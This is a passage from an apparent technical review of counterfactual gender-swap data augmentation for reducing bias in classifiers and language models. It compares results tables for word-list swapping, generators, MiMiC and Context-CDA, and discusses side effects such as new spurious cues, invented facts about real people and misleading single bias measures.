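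The 2023 generator by Tokpo and Calders helps to explain why fluency matters so little. The next table covers biographies.

| Copies added | Transfer accuracy | Perplexity | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.105 |
| Word list without names | 98.4% | 72.8 | 0.065 |
| Word list with names | 98.7% | 59.8 | 0.045 |
| Full generator | 99.0% | 59.7 | 0.043 |
| Generator trained on unrepaired pairs | 66.4% | 69.3 | 0.097 |
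| The same, without the discriminator | 50.9% | 68.7 | 0.162 |

The word list without names produces less fluent text than either of the faulty generators in the last two rows, but it reduces the gap far more because it changes the gender. Swapping names as well reduces the gap further. For a classifier, the important thing seems to be that every gender cue occurs equally often with each label. For example, "His Spinster of Accountancy" contains an absurd word, but it still replaces "her" with "his" in the biography.

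On the online comments, the word list with names left a smaller gap in true positives (0.021) than the generator did (0.039). These comments are weak evidence of how much augmentation helps. Without augmentation the gap was 0.94, so the classifier's predictions depended almost entirely on gender. The later FairFlow experiment had a similar imbalance but started from a gap of only 0.12.

### Copies that also change the profession

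Avitan and colleagues added their string counterfactuals to biographies from 28 professions. They combined the gaps for the K professions into one figure,

√( (1/K) · Σ gapₖ² )

which gives extra weight to professions with large gaps.

| Training data | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 14.3 | 86.4% |
| Originals without gendered words | 11.2 | 85.3% |
| Originals and LEACE copies | 13.0 | 86.6% |
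| Originals and MiMiC copies | 12.1 | 86.1% |
| Originals and MiMiC+ copies | 10.6 | 85.8% |

Only MiMiC+ beats deleting the gendered words, and by less than a point. It is also the version that exaggerates stereotypes, as when it moved the lawyer Barry Wax into family law. The exaggeration may be why it works, because the copy keeps the label "attorney" and the classifier therefore trains on attorneys' biographies that contain "she" along with other words typical of women's biographies. The same copies would be useless as test pairs and bad for training a model that writes text, since the model would learn to produce the stereotypes.

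These results and those of Gupta and colleagues show that deleting gendered words is a serious alternative to adding generated pairs when training classifiers. Deletion is not an option for a language model that has to write "he" and "she".

### When a language model learns from the copies

Clumsy copies can do more harm when training a language model than a classifier, because a language model learns to write from its training text, while a classifier only has to output a label. The results for Context-CDA show this. In this method, a larger model rewrites the word-swapped sentences with added context. The ideal value is 50 for the stereotype score and CrowS-Pairs, and a higher language score is better.

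| Model and training | Stereotype score | CrowS-Pairs | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no further training | 60.0 | 58.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT, word swapping | 58.6 | 55.0 | 68.4 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.8 | 53.4 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2, no further training | 63.2 | 51.5 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, word swapping | 57.3 | 50.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.1 | 50.8 | 75.3 |

The richer text improves the stereotype score by only about one point over word swapping, but it recovers most of the lost language ability. The two methods also did about equally well when Parihar and colleagues fine-tuned the models to predict professions and measured the gap between men and women.

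Their comparison with other methods is harder to interpret. SelfDebias leaves the model unchanged and lowers the probability of undesirable text during generation. It gives GPT-2 a stereotype score of 56.1 and a language score of 87.4. These scores look better than Context-CDA's, but the language score is also ten points above that of GPT-2 without debiasing, so the figures probably come from different test set-ups.

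Context-CDA dates from 2026, but the largest model Parihar and colleagues debiased with it was Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The other experiments here used models from 2018 and 2019 or close variants. Leading models of late 2026 are far larger and go through several further stages of training that could strengthen or undo the effect.

### How counterfactual data can add new patterns

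*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why edited training data sometimes makes a model worse. It studies edits that flip the label, such as changing "eating" to "drinking" so that a sentence contradicts the one before it. In its simplified model, each text has a label y of 1 or −1 and two kinds of features. Robust features, whose average is yμ, are always related to the label in the same way, while the relationship between spurious features and the label may not hold in new data.

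If the edits shift all the robust features by −2yμ, to the average of the opposite class, a linear model learns to ignore the spurious ones. But if they shift only some of the robust features, the rest look spurious too, and the model learns to neglect them. Let μ₁ be the part of μ that the edits change. When μ has length 1 and the other quantities have a similar standard size, the edited data does more harm than good if

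‖μ₁‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77

Joshi and He found the same problem in real data when they trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After training on edits that only inserted words, the model scored 67.8% on test items whose edits replaced words, compared with 75.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Many contradictions contain "not", and training on edited data also made the model rely more on this shortcut. As a result, its accuracy on sentences where "not" did not signal a contradiction fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

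Gender swaps, by contrast, edit the features that a model should ignore. If every text has a copy with the pronouns swapped and the label kept, each pronoun occurs equally often with each label, and a linear model gives pronouns no weight. Cues that the swap doesn't change, such as a women's college or a period of maternity leave, still help to predict the label. The model may rely on them more, because they carry some of the information it used to get from pronouns. This explanation fits the larger gap that Tokpo and Calders found when names stayed unchanged.

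Changes the generator makes besides swapping gender can become a new gender cue. Suppose 90 of 100 originals are about men, and the generator makes a gender-swapped copy of each. Of the 100 texts about women, 90 are copies, compared with 10 of the 100 about men. If the generator corrects spelling, correct spelling becomes a sign that a text is about a woman. Also running the originals through the generator, with their gender unchanged, would remove most of this difference.

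Training on counterfactual data can have side effects that the usual tests miss. Qian and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which hate-speech detectors trained on such data performed better on new datasets, but more often flagged harmless sentences that mentioned a group by name. The edits in that research differed somewhat from gender swaps, so training on gender swaps may not cause the same error, but the result is a reason to test for it.

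### False statements about real people

A language model learns facts as well as grammar from its pretraining text, so a passage about King Victor may teach it about a monarch who never existed. Qian and colleagues warn about tasks such as detecting misinformation, but they accept such invented facts in research. They say that one could even write about a past in which the first person on the moon was non-binary. Tokpo and Calders urge caution wherever facts matter.

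The six language tasks test skills such as grammar, sentiment and inference, not facts such as who ruled Britain in 1850, so it is unclear how much factual knowledge FairBERTa lost. The risk is probably greater when copies replace originals, because this removes the true statement from the passage, while adding copies keeps it but puts a contradiction next to it.

Swapping also weakens every association with gender, not only stereotypes. Few people would want a medical model to lose the link between prostate cancer and men. Qian and colleagues would like to see methods that target only harmful associations, but they started with this simple approach because people disagree about which ones are harmful.

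A team can limit the damage during pretraining by leaving passages about identifiable people and sex-linked conditions unchanged. In fine-tuning, whether to leave them unchanged depends on the task. A system that answers history questions needs the fact that Victoria was a queen, but a sentiment classifier doesn't.

### Claims that rest on one measure

A single bias score can be misleading. Gupta and colleagues' most balanced student model generated almost equal numbers of masculine and feminine continuations, but its classifier was as unfair as before. Three tests of its embeddings measured how strongly the model associates gender with career and family or with science, mathematics and the arts. The effect sizes were 0.53, 0.35 and 0.26, compared with 0.31, 0.31 and −0.07 after ordinary distillation, so the bias had grown by this measure.

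Testing a language model on its own is a poor substitute for testing it on the task it will perform. Qian and colleagues worry that even the name FairBERTa could lead people to assume that the model is fair. A developer who has trained a hiring classifier on gender pairs should measure the gap between its results for men and women on real applications. They should also count how often its prediction changes within a pair, using pairs from a different generator than the one used for training.
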